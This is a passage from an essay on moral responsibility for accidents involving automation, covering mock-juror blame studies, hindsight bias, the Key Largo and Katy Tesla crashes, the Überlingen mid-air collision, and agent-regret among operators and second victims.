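An AI system can't be a defendant in court, so jurors who blame one must shift the blame to another party or drop it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for harms such as a faked kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. They could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the system's user, or the system itself. About 36 percent assigned some to the system. They then learned that the system could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

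In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where people had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the system's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company. An operator could become a moral crumple zone in this way even if nobody wanted to protect the technology. But Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on what the researchers compare. Awad's and Avery's participants were all in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

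### A nurse and a badly designed system

Participants in these experiments mostly knew little about how well designed the machine was. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments that varied what participants knew about the design. In the scenario, an AI system in a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

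The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. She either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. People judged her about equally responsible in the first two roles, although regulators treat the difference between them as important. Having no part changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

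The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two requirements for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When the system didn't meet them, people held the board and the IT staff more responsible but didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. The increases were fairly small, with the system's design accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in the board's ratings and 2 percent in the IT staff's, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

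People don't contradict themselves if they blame a board more without blaming a nurse less, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. Whether they should have blamed her less depends on what she could see. If the patient was obviously very ill, a badly designed system is a poor excuse for leaving him in the waiting room. If she had to rely on the system and nobody in the hospital understood its limits, she had much less chance to know that it was wrong, and people should have blamed her less.

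Onlookers do pay some attention to control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. So people notice whether an operator has a role, but they seem much worse at considering whether the operator had enough time to perform it. This is the same mistake as assuming that an operator has control because the button works.

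### Knowing how it ended

In nearly all these stories, the participants knew that something had gone wrong. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while readers who were told the British had won gave it 57 percent. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and the bias remained.

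Outcome bias can arise even when everybody knows the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a doctor who decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, although 8 percent of patients die from the operation. People rated the decision better if the man lived than if he died, even though the risk was the same in both versions. Hindsight bias makes onlookers exaggerate what a supervisor of automation should have known, and outcome bias can then make them judge the supervisor's actions more harshly.

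Expertise doesn't protect people from these effects. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) had 112 anaesthetists, who spend much of their working lives watching monitors, review cases in which a patient had been injured. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one and left the rest of the case the same, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. In studies by Niek Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), with 1,729 participants in total, legal professionals judged a company director more harshly, and a bankruptcy more foreseeable, when they knew the company had gone bankrupt.

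Hindsight can also lead people to blame employers. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked mock jurors about a city that could pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter, in case of a flood. Among jurors told only that a flood was possible, 24 percent thought the city should pay. Among those told that the flood had happened, 57 percent thought the city had been negligent for not paying. Instructions warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

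In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people to investigate how outcomes affect blame. A harmful outcome made harm seem more probable in retrospect, which made the person being judged seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. *They should have known better* reports similar judgments of a driver. The outcome had a fairly small effect on how much people blamed her, mostly by changing how negligent she seemed, but a much larger effect on how severely they wanted to punish her.

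The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019) that it can be rational to revise such estimates after the event. Suppose an onlooker doesn't know whether a ten-second look away from a certain road carries a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and thinks the two equally likely. The average chance is:

(0.001 + 0.00001) ÷ 2 = 0.000505, or about 1 in 2,000

If a crash then happens, the higher figure becomes 100 times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to:

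(100 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.00001) ÷ 101 = 0.00099, or about 1 in 1,000

The onlooker has good reason to think the road is about twice as dangerous as they previously thought. But this doesn't justify blaming the driver more, because she had to decide without knowing there would be a crash. Hedden's argument also doesn't apply to people who already know the odds, as Baron and Hershey's participants did. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the shifts they found are distortions, not sensible learning.

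### Ways to make onlookers fairer

Outcomes seem to affect blame less when people compare them side by side. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery showed the same people two agents who behaved alike, one lucky and one unlucky. The vast majority judged the two equally blameworthy, though the outcome still affected their judgments of punishment more than their judgments of blame. When each person saw only one case, the outcome affected blame as well, which Kneer and Machery attribute to differences in how probable the harm seemed.

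Seeing both cases may prompt people to look consistent. But whatever the right view of the Northwest pilots, the result suggests that many people who blame the unlucky more don't think they should when they notice it. A jury sees only one outcome, but an employer could ask a review panel to judge the port operator's four seconds both as they happened and as if the mechanic had stepped out of the way. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies for hindsight bias and found some promising, though not all worked.

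Another remedy is to tell people about the difficulties operators face. Avery repeated the bail experiment with 80 people and gave half of them information about how handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. The informed group's average was 49.4, almost exactly equal fault, while the other group's was 38.3. This is encouraging, but the information told people outright that handovers set the recipient up for failure, so some may have followed the hint. The informed group's answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 28 points instead of 18. Avery suggests that some participants may have blamed the judge more because they now thought a poor performance was likely.

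Studies of radiologists show why more specific information can help. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. They judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. That can be fair, since the radiologist had an extra warning, but how much a warning is worth depends on how many are false. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show an abnormality, and the system flags 9 of these and a tenth of the 990 normal scans:

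9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8 percent

Only one flag in twelve is right, so a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them. Someone who knows only that the system was right this time can easily think the radiologist was foolish to disagree. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors who knew the system's error rates judged radiologists less harshly.

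They were also less likely to find a radiologist liable for an error if the radiologist had agreed with the AI system. This gives radiologists a reason to defer to the AI even when their own judgment is better. But jurors are also more lenient toward a radiologist who has visibly taken care. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people. Nearly 75 percent thought a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for one who had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake.

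### Is the public right to blame the driver?

The people in Beckers's experiment may have been right. A driver who switches on partial automation accepts a duty to watch the road. If she then gets distracted and can't take over in time, her reduced ability is her own fault. It would be odd to hold her less responsible because of it, since we don't excuse drunk drivers for reacting slowly.

This is a good reply for the driver who chose to use the entertainment system. It explains why people didn't hold her less responsible when they saw that she was less able to act, and why they held her more responsible when she was distracted. It can also explain much of Awad's result, since a person, arguably unlike a machine, can accept a duty to monitor and neglect it. The nurse may likewise have had a duty to look at the patient, whatever the system recommended.

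The reply works less well for the driver whose mind wandered. She neglected the same duty, so she may be equally "responsible" in the sense that watching was her job, but mind-wandering is normally less blameworthy than choosing to look away. The reply is even harder to apply to the driver who was paying attention. She did watch, yet people still seem to have held her far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. Even if her duty was to prevent the crash, she could have failed in it without being at fault.

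The duty also can't explain why people's views of Avery's judge depended on who gave the advice, because the judge's duty was the same. Avery had described both advisers as true experts who performed extremely well, so the judge had no clear reason to check the AI system more carefully than the human expert. And information about handovers should have made little difference if participants had already understood how hard the duty was to carry out. The duty can't explain the effects of hindsight either, since a driver has to watch an empty road just as carefully as one with a pedestrian on it.

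Researchers could test the reply by presenting people with the same crash, but in a conditionally automated car whose driver was allowed to look away. If people blamed that driver just as much, the duty to watch could not be their reason for blaming the driver.

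## Tesla crashes in Key Largo and Katy: who may blame the driver?

The people in these experiments had no part in the crashes they judged. After a real crash, some of the blame comes from the company that built the car. If the driver wasn't at fault, that blame is undeserved, whoever it comes from. Someone who thinks the Lion Air crew did all they could can reject Boeing's criticism of them without considering Boeing's own conduct. It matters who is blaming the driver only when the driver was at fault and the blamer shares the fault. The driver can then admit the fault and still object that the blamer is in no position to criticize.

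If that answer is right, the company lacks standing to blame the driver. Standing is an entitlement to blame someone. People may lose it through complicity or hypocrisy, even when the person they blame is at fault.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, a man was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, switched on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. A message on the dashboard warned that the cruise control would not brake. A little over a minute later, he was reaching down for his dropped phone as the car came to a T-junction.

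The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed an alert. The car ran the stop sign and pushed the Tahoe into a couple, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend.

The driver told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that nothing had prevented him from acting. He also said he had known before the crash that it was his job to notice stop signs. So he had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. In his favour, he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although the two sides disputed what he believed.

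He also had plenty of evidence that he didn't watch the road. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, or about one every four days. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had a record of all this, but it didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

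### The trial and the appeal

Tesla said the crash had "nothing to do" with Autopilot and "was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025). The driver had settled separately with the victims' side, so Tesla was the only defendant. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so made drivers inattentive. They also argued that the system was defective because it failed to recognise the parked vehicle and brake.

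Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. According to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she wrote that the driver's admissions didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim but kept the claim that Tesla had failed to warn of Autopilot's risks, partly because owners might have trouble finding them in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

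In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and 67 percent on the driver. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the award, or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

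### What 67 percent of the fault means

The jury's percentages divide a bill, so unlike blame they have to add up to 100. Suppose the jury had also found the county at fault for leaving the junction badly lit, and had given it 25 percent. If the ratio between the other two stayed the same, their shares would be:

Driver: 67 × 0.75 = 50 percent

Tesla: 33 × 0.75 = 25 percent

The driver would have done exactly what he did before and would deserve about as much blame. The percentages also don't measure how bad the conduct was. Two people might split the fault 67 to 33 whether they both made small slips or both did something dreadful.

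Tesla's 33 percent also doesn't show by itself that anyone there behaved badly. The claim about Autopilot's design was for strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was careful. The punitive damages come closer to moral blame, since Florida law reserves them for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) attacks that part of the verdict, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

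Having a smaller percentage also doesn't entitle a party to blame one with a larger percentage. The lookout in a robbery may have done less than the gunman, but that doesn't entitle him to blame the gunman for stealing.

### Tesla was right about the pedal in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front wall of a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver, who was delivering food, told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode and that he had changed the music and eventually "passed out" (Reuters, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). Full Self-Driving only partially automates driving.

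Three days later, Tesla's head of AI wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. The family's lawyer replied that social media was no place to litigate the case and that Tesla clearly had data the family had not seen (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), came out on 15 July and confirmed what Tesla had said about the pedal. The driver had engaged the system, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed on a street with a 30 mph limit.

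Anyone who had dismissed Tesla's statement because of Key Largo would have been wrong. Doubts about a company's standing to blame someone are not evidence that its factual claims are false. But Tesla did have an interest in the answer, which was a good reason for someone else to check the data.

The data show how far down the pedal went but not why. The driver may have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. According to court documents cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators also found that he had searched for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Those searches would fit a driver impatient with the software, but many impatient drivers never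 floor the pedal on a residential street. If he passed out without warning, he isn't to blame, so it doesn't matter who has standing to blame him.

The Katy driver's guilt is undecided. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea by 16 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its final report was due 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. The woman's family is suing Tesla and the driver. A court may have to consider whether the car should have accepted full acceleration on a street that ends at a row of houses. One reason to allow it is that drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to get out of danger.

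### How people lose standing

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen describes two ways to silence a critic without denying the charge. You can say that the critic has done the same thing, or that the critic is involved in what you did, perhaps because they gave you the means or left you no decent alternative. Cohen accepts that such a critic's opinion may still be correct, but argues that the critic loses the right to condemn.

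In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrisy is wrong because the hypocrite treats his own interests as if they counted for more than other people's. People dislike facing disapproval, and the hypocrite exposes others to it while sheltering himself from it for the same sort of conduct.

Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller build on this idea of equality in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They think the right to blame people for breaking a moral norm depends on the moral equality of persons. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking the norm, and has no good reason for the difference. He loses the right to blame because he rejects the equality it depends on. He loses it only for that norm, so a man who is hypocritical about using a phone while driving can still blame a burglar.

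Patrick Todd argues in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) that complicity, like hypocrisy, takes away people's standing to blame only when it shows that they aren't committed to the values they appeal to. Suppose an engineer at a carmaker argued for years that its system should not work on country roads, lost the argument, and went on writing the code. On Todd's view she can blame a driver who misuses it, because her years of objecting show that she cares. If involvement counted against people by itself, she would have less standing than a passer-by who had never thought about the matter. Todd's verdict seems better, though the engineer should mention her own part when she blames the driver.

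Macalester Bell doubts that blamers need standing of this kind. In *The Standing to Blame* (2013), she points out that hypocrisy is a fault in a blamer, but so are arrogance and pettiness, and we don't usually say that a petty person has no right to blame. Blame from a hypocrite can still teach the person blamed something or defend a value, and "look who's talking" is often a way to avoid fair criticism. Fritz and Miller reply that a petty blamer, unlike a hypocrite, doesn't reject the equality that gives people the right to blame. This reply will only persuade someone who already agrees that the right comes from equality.

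Bell is right that the driver in Key Largo shouldn't ignore a true criticism just because Tesla made it. But when we blame people, we usually also demand that they answer to us, with an apology or at least an explanation. The driver owed such an answer to the injured man and the dead woman's family, whatever Tesla had done, but it is hard to see why he would owe one to Tesla.

### Marketing as a ground of complicity

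Before the Key Largo driver bought his car, Tesla stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In a 2017 talk, Elon Musk predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. But there was no evidence that the driver had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands.

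If a company is complicit because its marketing encouraged a driver to look away, that marketing must have reached him. Tesla makes a similar point in a separate case brought by buyers who say it deceived them about self-driving features. It argues that nobody has proved that all of them saw the statement in question on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The trial judge had thought buyers of an expensive package "highly likely" to visit the site because Tesla sells directly, not through independent dealers, as quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). That inference is sensible for buyers in general but may be wrong about a particular driver.

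On Todd's view, the commercial matters even if this driver never saw it, because it is evidence of what the company cared about. A firm that tells the public the driver is a legal formality doesn't seem very committed to having drivers watch the road. But there is also evidence on the other side, because each time a driver switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, the car displayed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

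Every owner sees the names Tesla gives its driver-assistance systems. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that experts and regulators called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and that Tesla has since added "(Supervised)". In a California case about a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, a judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading in a ruling before trial, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (IT之家, 2026). Tesla settled that case, so no jury decided what the name had led the driver to believe. The Key Largo driver testified that he knew Autopilot didn't make his car self-driving. The name may have encouraged him to think that Autopilot would brake for a parked vehicle, but not that he was no longer the driver.

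### Design as a better ground

Tesla's design choices connect it to this driver much more directly than its advertising does. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road. The NTSB had recommended in 2017, after the crash in Williston, that carmakers prevent this kind of use. Tesla also had the records of his strikeouts and had designed a penalty he could clear by parking for a moment.

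Tesla can fairly argue that Autopilot may not have caused the crash. The victims' own experts conceded that the driver might have reached for his phone even without it, and other drivers have run that stop sign in ordinary cars. But a person can be complicit in a dangerous habit without having caused a particular accident. A barman who keeps serving a customer he knows drives home drunk is complicit in the drunk driving, even if the customer would have found another bar.

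Whether Tesla is also a hypocrite depends on which rule we say the driver broke. Tesla isn't a driver, so it has never broken the rule that drivers must watch the road. But if the rule is that people should not ignore repeated signs that somebody may get hurt, the driver broke it and apparently Tesla did too. The broader rule comes closer to explaining why the driver was wrong to look away, so Tesla can't easily avoid the charge of hypocrisy by choosing the narrower one. The same goes for Uber, which fired operators for using phones but rarely checked its recordings of them.

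So Tesla's standing to blame the Key Largo driver seems weak. That doesn't make the driver a moral crumple zone, because he had 11 seconds and a clear view. On Todd's account, Tesla can regain standing if it becomes committed to the value. In a December 2023 recall, Tesla changed its software so that it could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. That is better evidence of commitment than a new name, although Tesla made the change only after a long federal investigation.

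### Regulators and other drivers

American carmakers can sell partial automation without getting a regulator's approval first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology in a decade, Condon reports. An agency that had seen so many of these crashes would sound odd scolding one driver as if nobody could have expected his. But NHTSA is less complicit than Tesla, because it didn't design the system or profit from it, and it needed evidence before it could act. The NTSB is in a better position than NHTSA to blame the driver, because it can only make recommendations and had already made the relevant one.

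Prosecutors also act for a state that allowed these cars on its roads, but that does not remove their standing to blame the driver. Duff argued in *Blame, Moral Standing and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Trial* (2010) that a state can lose the standing to try people it has seriously wronged. He had in mind citizens whom their society has excluded or treated with great injustice. Letting a man buy a car with misleadingly named software is far less serious. If permission were enough to remove standing, a state could not prosecute a drunk driver who had been drinking in a bar it licensed.

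Another owner who reads messages while her car steers itself may be quick to condemn the driver in Key Largo. On Fritz and Miller's view, she loses her standing to blame him if she excuses herself, not merely because she has the same habit. If she judges herself as harshly, she can blame him for looking away, though she can hardly treat him as a different kind of person just because nobody was standing in front of her car. Wallace thinks that blaming others commits us to examining our own conduct, which could make the roads safer here. An owner who reads about the crash, checks how often her car has warned her, and puts her phone in the glove compartment has done more for safety than one who posts an angry comment.

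### Can a company blame anyone?

If blame is resentment, a company can't blame anyone, because it doesn't feel anything. We would have to ask instead whether the people who speak for it, such as the executive who posted about Katy, may blame the driver. His standing to blame might differ from Tesla's, depending on what he had done about the system's design.

But blame can also be a judgment that someone did wrong, together with a protest or a change in how one treats them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can hold judgments and act on them even when most of its members disagree. If so, a company can blame someone in this second sense when it issues a statement through its normal procedures. People who think a company can deserve blame should find this easy to accept, since a company that can recognise reasons and act on them can presumably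 also judge that others have failed to do so.

The driver has little reason to care which account is right, because a statement that he alone caused a death harms his reputation whether or not anyone at the company resents him. The statement also reaches many more people than his reply will.

### Discipline and defence in court

Tesla lacked standing to blame the driver, but it could still defend itself. A defendant who says "the driver caused this" is disputing a claim for money and may be right. If partly responsible defendants weren't allowed to raise anyone else's part, juries couldn't divide fault. The American doctrine of "clean hands" resembles lost standing, because it lets courts deny certain remedies to a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. But it doesn't stop a defendant from proving facts.

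A defence can still be unfair to the driver if it exaggerates his role in the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla continued to argue that the car was not defective and that he was the sole cause. If that is false, Tesla is scapegoating him, however good its own record is. He was a witness, not a party, so he had no lawyer in the courtroom to respond on his behalf.

Whether it is fair to discipline an operator depends on what the discipline is for. An employer can take an inattentive operator off the job to protect the public, however badly the employer has behaved, because her inattention is just as dangerous to pedestrians either way. But dismissing her as a punishment condemns her, and an employer should not condemn an operator for a practice it encouraged or knowingly tolerated. Similarly, Tesla could have locked the Key Largo driver out of Autopilot after his fifth or tenth strikeout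 without claiming a right to blame him.

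## The Überlingen collision: what operators feel and suffer afterwards

Taking an operator off the job may protect the public, but the operator still has to live with what happened. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. The air traffic controller who had been directing both aircraft died less than twenty months later.

### Two workstations and one controller

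*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the controller's night. He was working in Zurich for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. His colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, which managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were rearranging the control system. Their work disabled the visual alert that normally warned controllers when two aircraft were getting too close, and it cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres.

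Then a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation, which had a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale, so he had to roll his chair between the two. He tried seven times to phone the airport on the backup telephone system, which was faulty.

Meanwhile a Tupolev airliner flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying north were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which works independently of controllers and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

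| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich if it had been on |
| 128 | Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, get an alert and start trying to phone Zurich |
| 103 | The last moment for a normal descent to keep the aircraft the required distance apart |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The collision-avoidance systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
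| 29 | The controller, unaware of this, repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending, but he doesn't hear them |

The Tupolev's crew kept descending, although one pilot pointed out twice that the system was telling them to climb. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against the system's advice.

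Either the controller or the collision-avoidance systems, acting alone, would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed 1,110 feet beneath it. The BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed their collision-avoidance system if the controller had not already told them to descend.

The controller in Zurich was directing traffic himself, with weakened automated aids, rather than supervising automation. The port operator was a backup for the machine, whereas the alert in Zurich was a backup for the controller. So the controller couldn't say that a machine had caused the danger and he had only been slow to stop it. He couldn't blame boredom either, because he had too much to do.

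The investigators' findings suggest that the controller was partly at fault. They thought one controller could have handled the three aircraft safely, and that regular checks of the radar should have revealed the conflict. He also hadn't read the written instructions about the maintenance, as he was required to do, but reading them would not have told him that the visual alert would be off. One of the people in the room was there to support him, but nobody had told him that. He seems to deserve some blame for neglecting the two aircraft, but less than the managers who let one person do all this during maintenance.

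### The controller's statement and his death

Two weeks later, he issued a statement through his lawyer. According to Swissinfo's *Air traffic controller admits failure of system*, he described himself as part of a network of people and equipment, and said the accident "only happened because there were shortcomings in the network". He said it was his duty to do everything to prevent such accidents, but did not say that he had done it badly. Digital Journal's *Swiss Traffic Controller Acknowledges Errors* reported that he expressed grief and sympathy for the families' "irreplaceable losses".

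On 24 February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision went to the controller's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death in front of his wife. A Zurich court found the man guilty of intentional killing and sentenced him to eight years in prison, according to Swissinfo's *Kaloyev found guilty of intentional killing* (2005). The killing also affected the controller's colleagues. Greber reported for Swissinfo that flights over the Zurich area fell by 40 percent the next day, out of consideration for staff and for security, and that some staff had police protection.

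The investigators published their report three months after his death. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three Skyguide managers and a project leader of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*.

### Regret without fault

The controller had made mistakes, so he had some reason to feel guilty. Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver has no reason to feel guilty, but he feels agent-regret, which differs from both guilt and a bystander's regret.

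Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, distinguishes agent-regret from a bystander's regret and from remorse. A bystander, or anyone who hears about the accident, can wish that the child had lived. The driver's regret is about something he did, and it moves him to apologise and make amends, which would make no sense for a bystander. Remorse, which is similar to guilt, also belongs only to the person who acted, but it involves believing that one was at fault, which agent-regret does not require.

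Sussman points out that our reactions to the driver are odd. If he tried to apologise, we would tell him there was nothing to forgive. But if he had already worked that out and felt no need to apologise, we would think something was wrong with him.

Williams believed that agent-regret is fitting, not merely understandable. He called it "a kind of insanity" never to feel it, because people can't detach themselves from everything they do unintentionally and still keep their identity as agents. *Reasons for Regret* gives a related account, in which the central thought in agent-regret is "how much better if I had done otherwise". Someone who thinks this after an accident accepts the action as their own and takes a kind of responsibility for it.

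The obvious objection is that the driver knows nothing relevant that the bystanders don't, so if they would be wrong to blame him, it is hard to see how he could be right to blame himself. Perhaps he is confusing remorse with ordinary regret. People who think so can still admire him for it, since, as Sussman says, some irrational feelings may be virtues. Sussman himself thinks agent-regret is rational because luck makes antagonism between people unavoidable, which is a different reason from Williams's.

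The strength of the objection depends on how much self-blame agent-regret contains. David Enoch thinks the driver should feel that he owes something like an apology but shouldn't reproach himself. Sussman replies that this misdescribes the experience. Sussman may be right about what drivers feel, but a feeling can be partly fitting. The driver is right to think of the death as something he did, but wrong if he also thinks he deserves blame for it.

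### What a faultless operator may owe

Williams held that the driver must feel a need to make amends personally, so payments from a common insurance fund would not satisfy that need. This seems right for an apology or a visit, but less so for money, because the family needs the same amount whoever pays.

Sussman's example of a doctor is a better guide to what an operator may owe. The doctor rightly leaves one patient waiting while she treats several others who need her more. She has done nothing wrong, but she may owe him an explanation, and she has reason to listen to his anger without taking offence. An operator who was not at fault for a death can likewise tell the family truthfully what happened and listen to them.

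She shouldn't confess to a mistake she didn't make. That would mislead the family about why the person died, and it could help her employer escape blame. She also doesn't owe the family endless patience with accusations, let alone threats. If she is facing a lawsuit, her lawyer may advise her not to speak to them at all, which could leave both her and the family worse off.

### When the machine did it

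Agent-regret may apply to a supervisor of automation even though she only failed to stop a machine, whereas the lorry driver hit the child himself. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* mostly considers people who caused the harm, but it mentions Enoch's suggestion that we feel something similar when our country or someone we love does something terrible. A supervisor with a stop button is much closer to the harm than we are in those cases.

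The controllers in Karlsruhe only failed to stop the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times, then watched the aircraft collide on their radar. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to consult the responsible controller first, and they couldn't reach him. The BFU could not determine whether either crew was listening to that frequency. The Karlsruhe controllers don't seem to have done anything wrong. But unlike someone who read about the collision in a newspaper, each of them could think "if only I had broadcast a warning", and nobody could tell them for certain that it would have made no difference.

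Such a thought is fitting only if acting differently could have helped. The port operator would have saved the mechanic's leg if she had happened to be looking at the right screen, even if nobody could fairly have expected her to be. On the tenth flight in the drone experiment, no action could save the drone, so an overseer who regrets not pressing a different button is mistaken, and telling her so should help.

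### Second victims

Most of the research on how people feel after such events comes from medicine. In *Medical error: the second victim* (2000), the physician Albert Wu recalled a fellow trainee who had missed signs of a dangerous heart condition. Their colleagues soon heard and judged the trainee incompetent. Wu privately wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. He called doctors who make such mistakes second victims. Researchers now use the term for workers psychologically harmed by being involved in an accident that injured someone else.

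A review by Deborah Seys and colleagues (2013) found estimates that this affects between 10.4 and 43.3 percent of health workers involved in such events. *Understanding the Second Victim Phenomenon Among Healthcare Workers in an Italian Hospital* still describes the evidence on prevalence as limited. It also reports that some people become better at their work, while others become anxious and constantly alert, or leave the profession.

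Isolde Busch and colleagues (2020) combined 18 studies of 11,649 health workers. Among second victims, 81 percent had troubling memories, 72 percent felt regret or remorse, 51 percent felt guilt and 35 percent had difficulty sleeping. We can't tell from these figures how many felt agent-regret without guilt, because the 72 percent figure combines regret with remorse.

*Second Victims in Intensive Care* describes 20 Austrian nurses in more detail. All 20 reported guilt, 11 had flashbacks, and 11 checked things more than before. Since all of them had symptoms after an adverse event, the study can't show how common guilt is among nurses in general. The symptoms also don't show whether the nurses were at fault.

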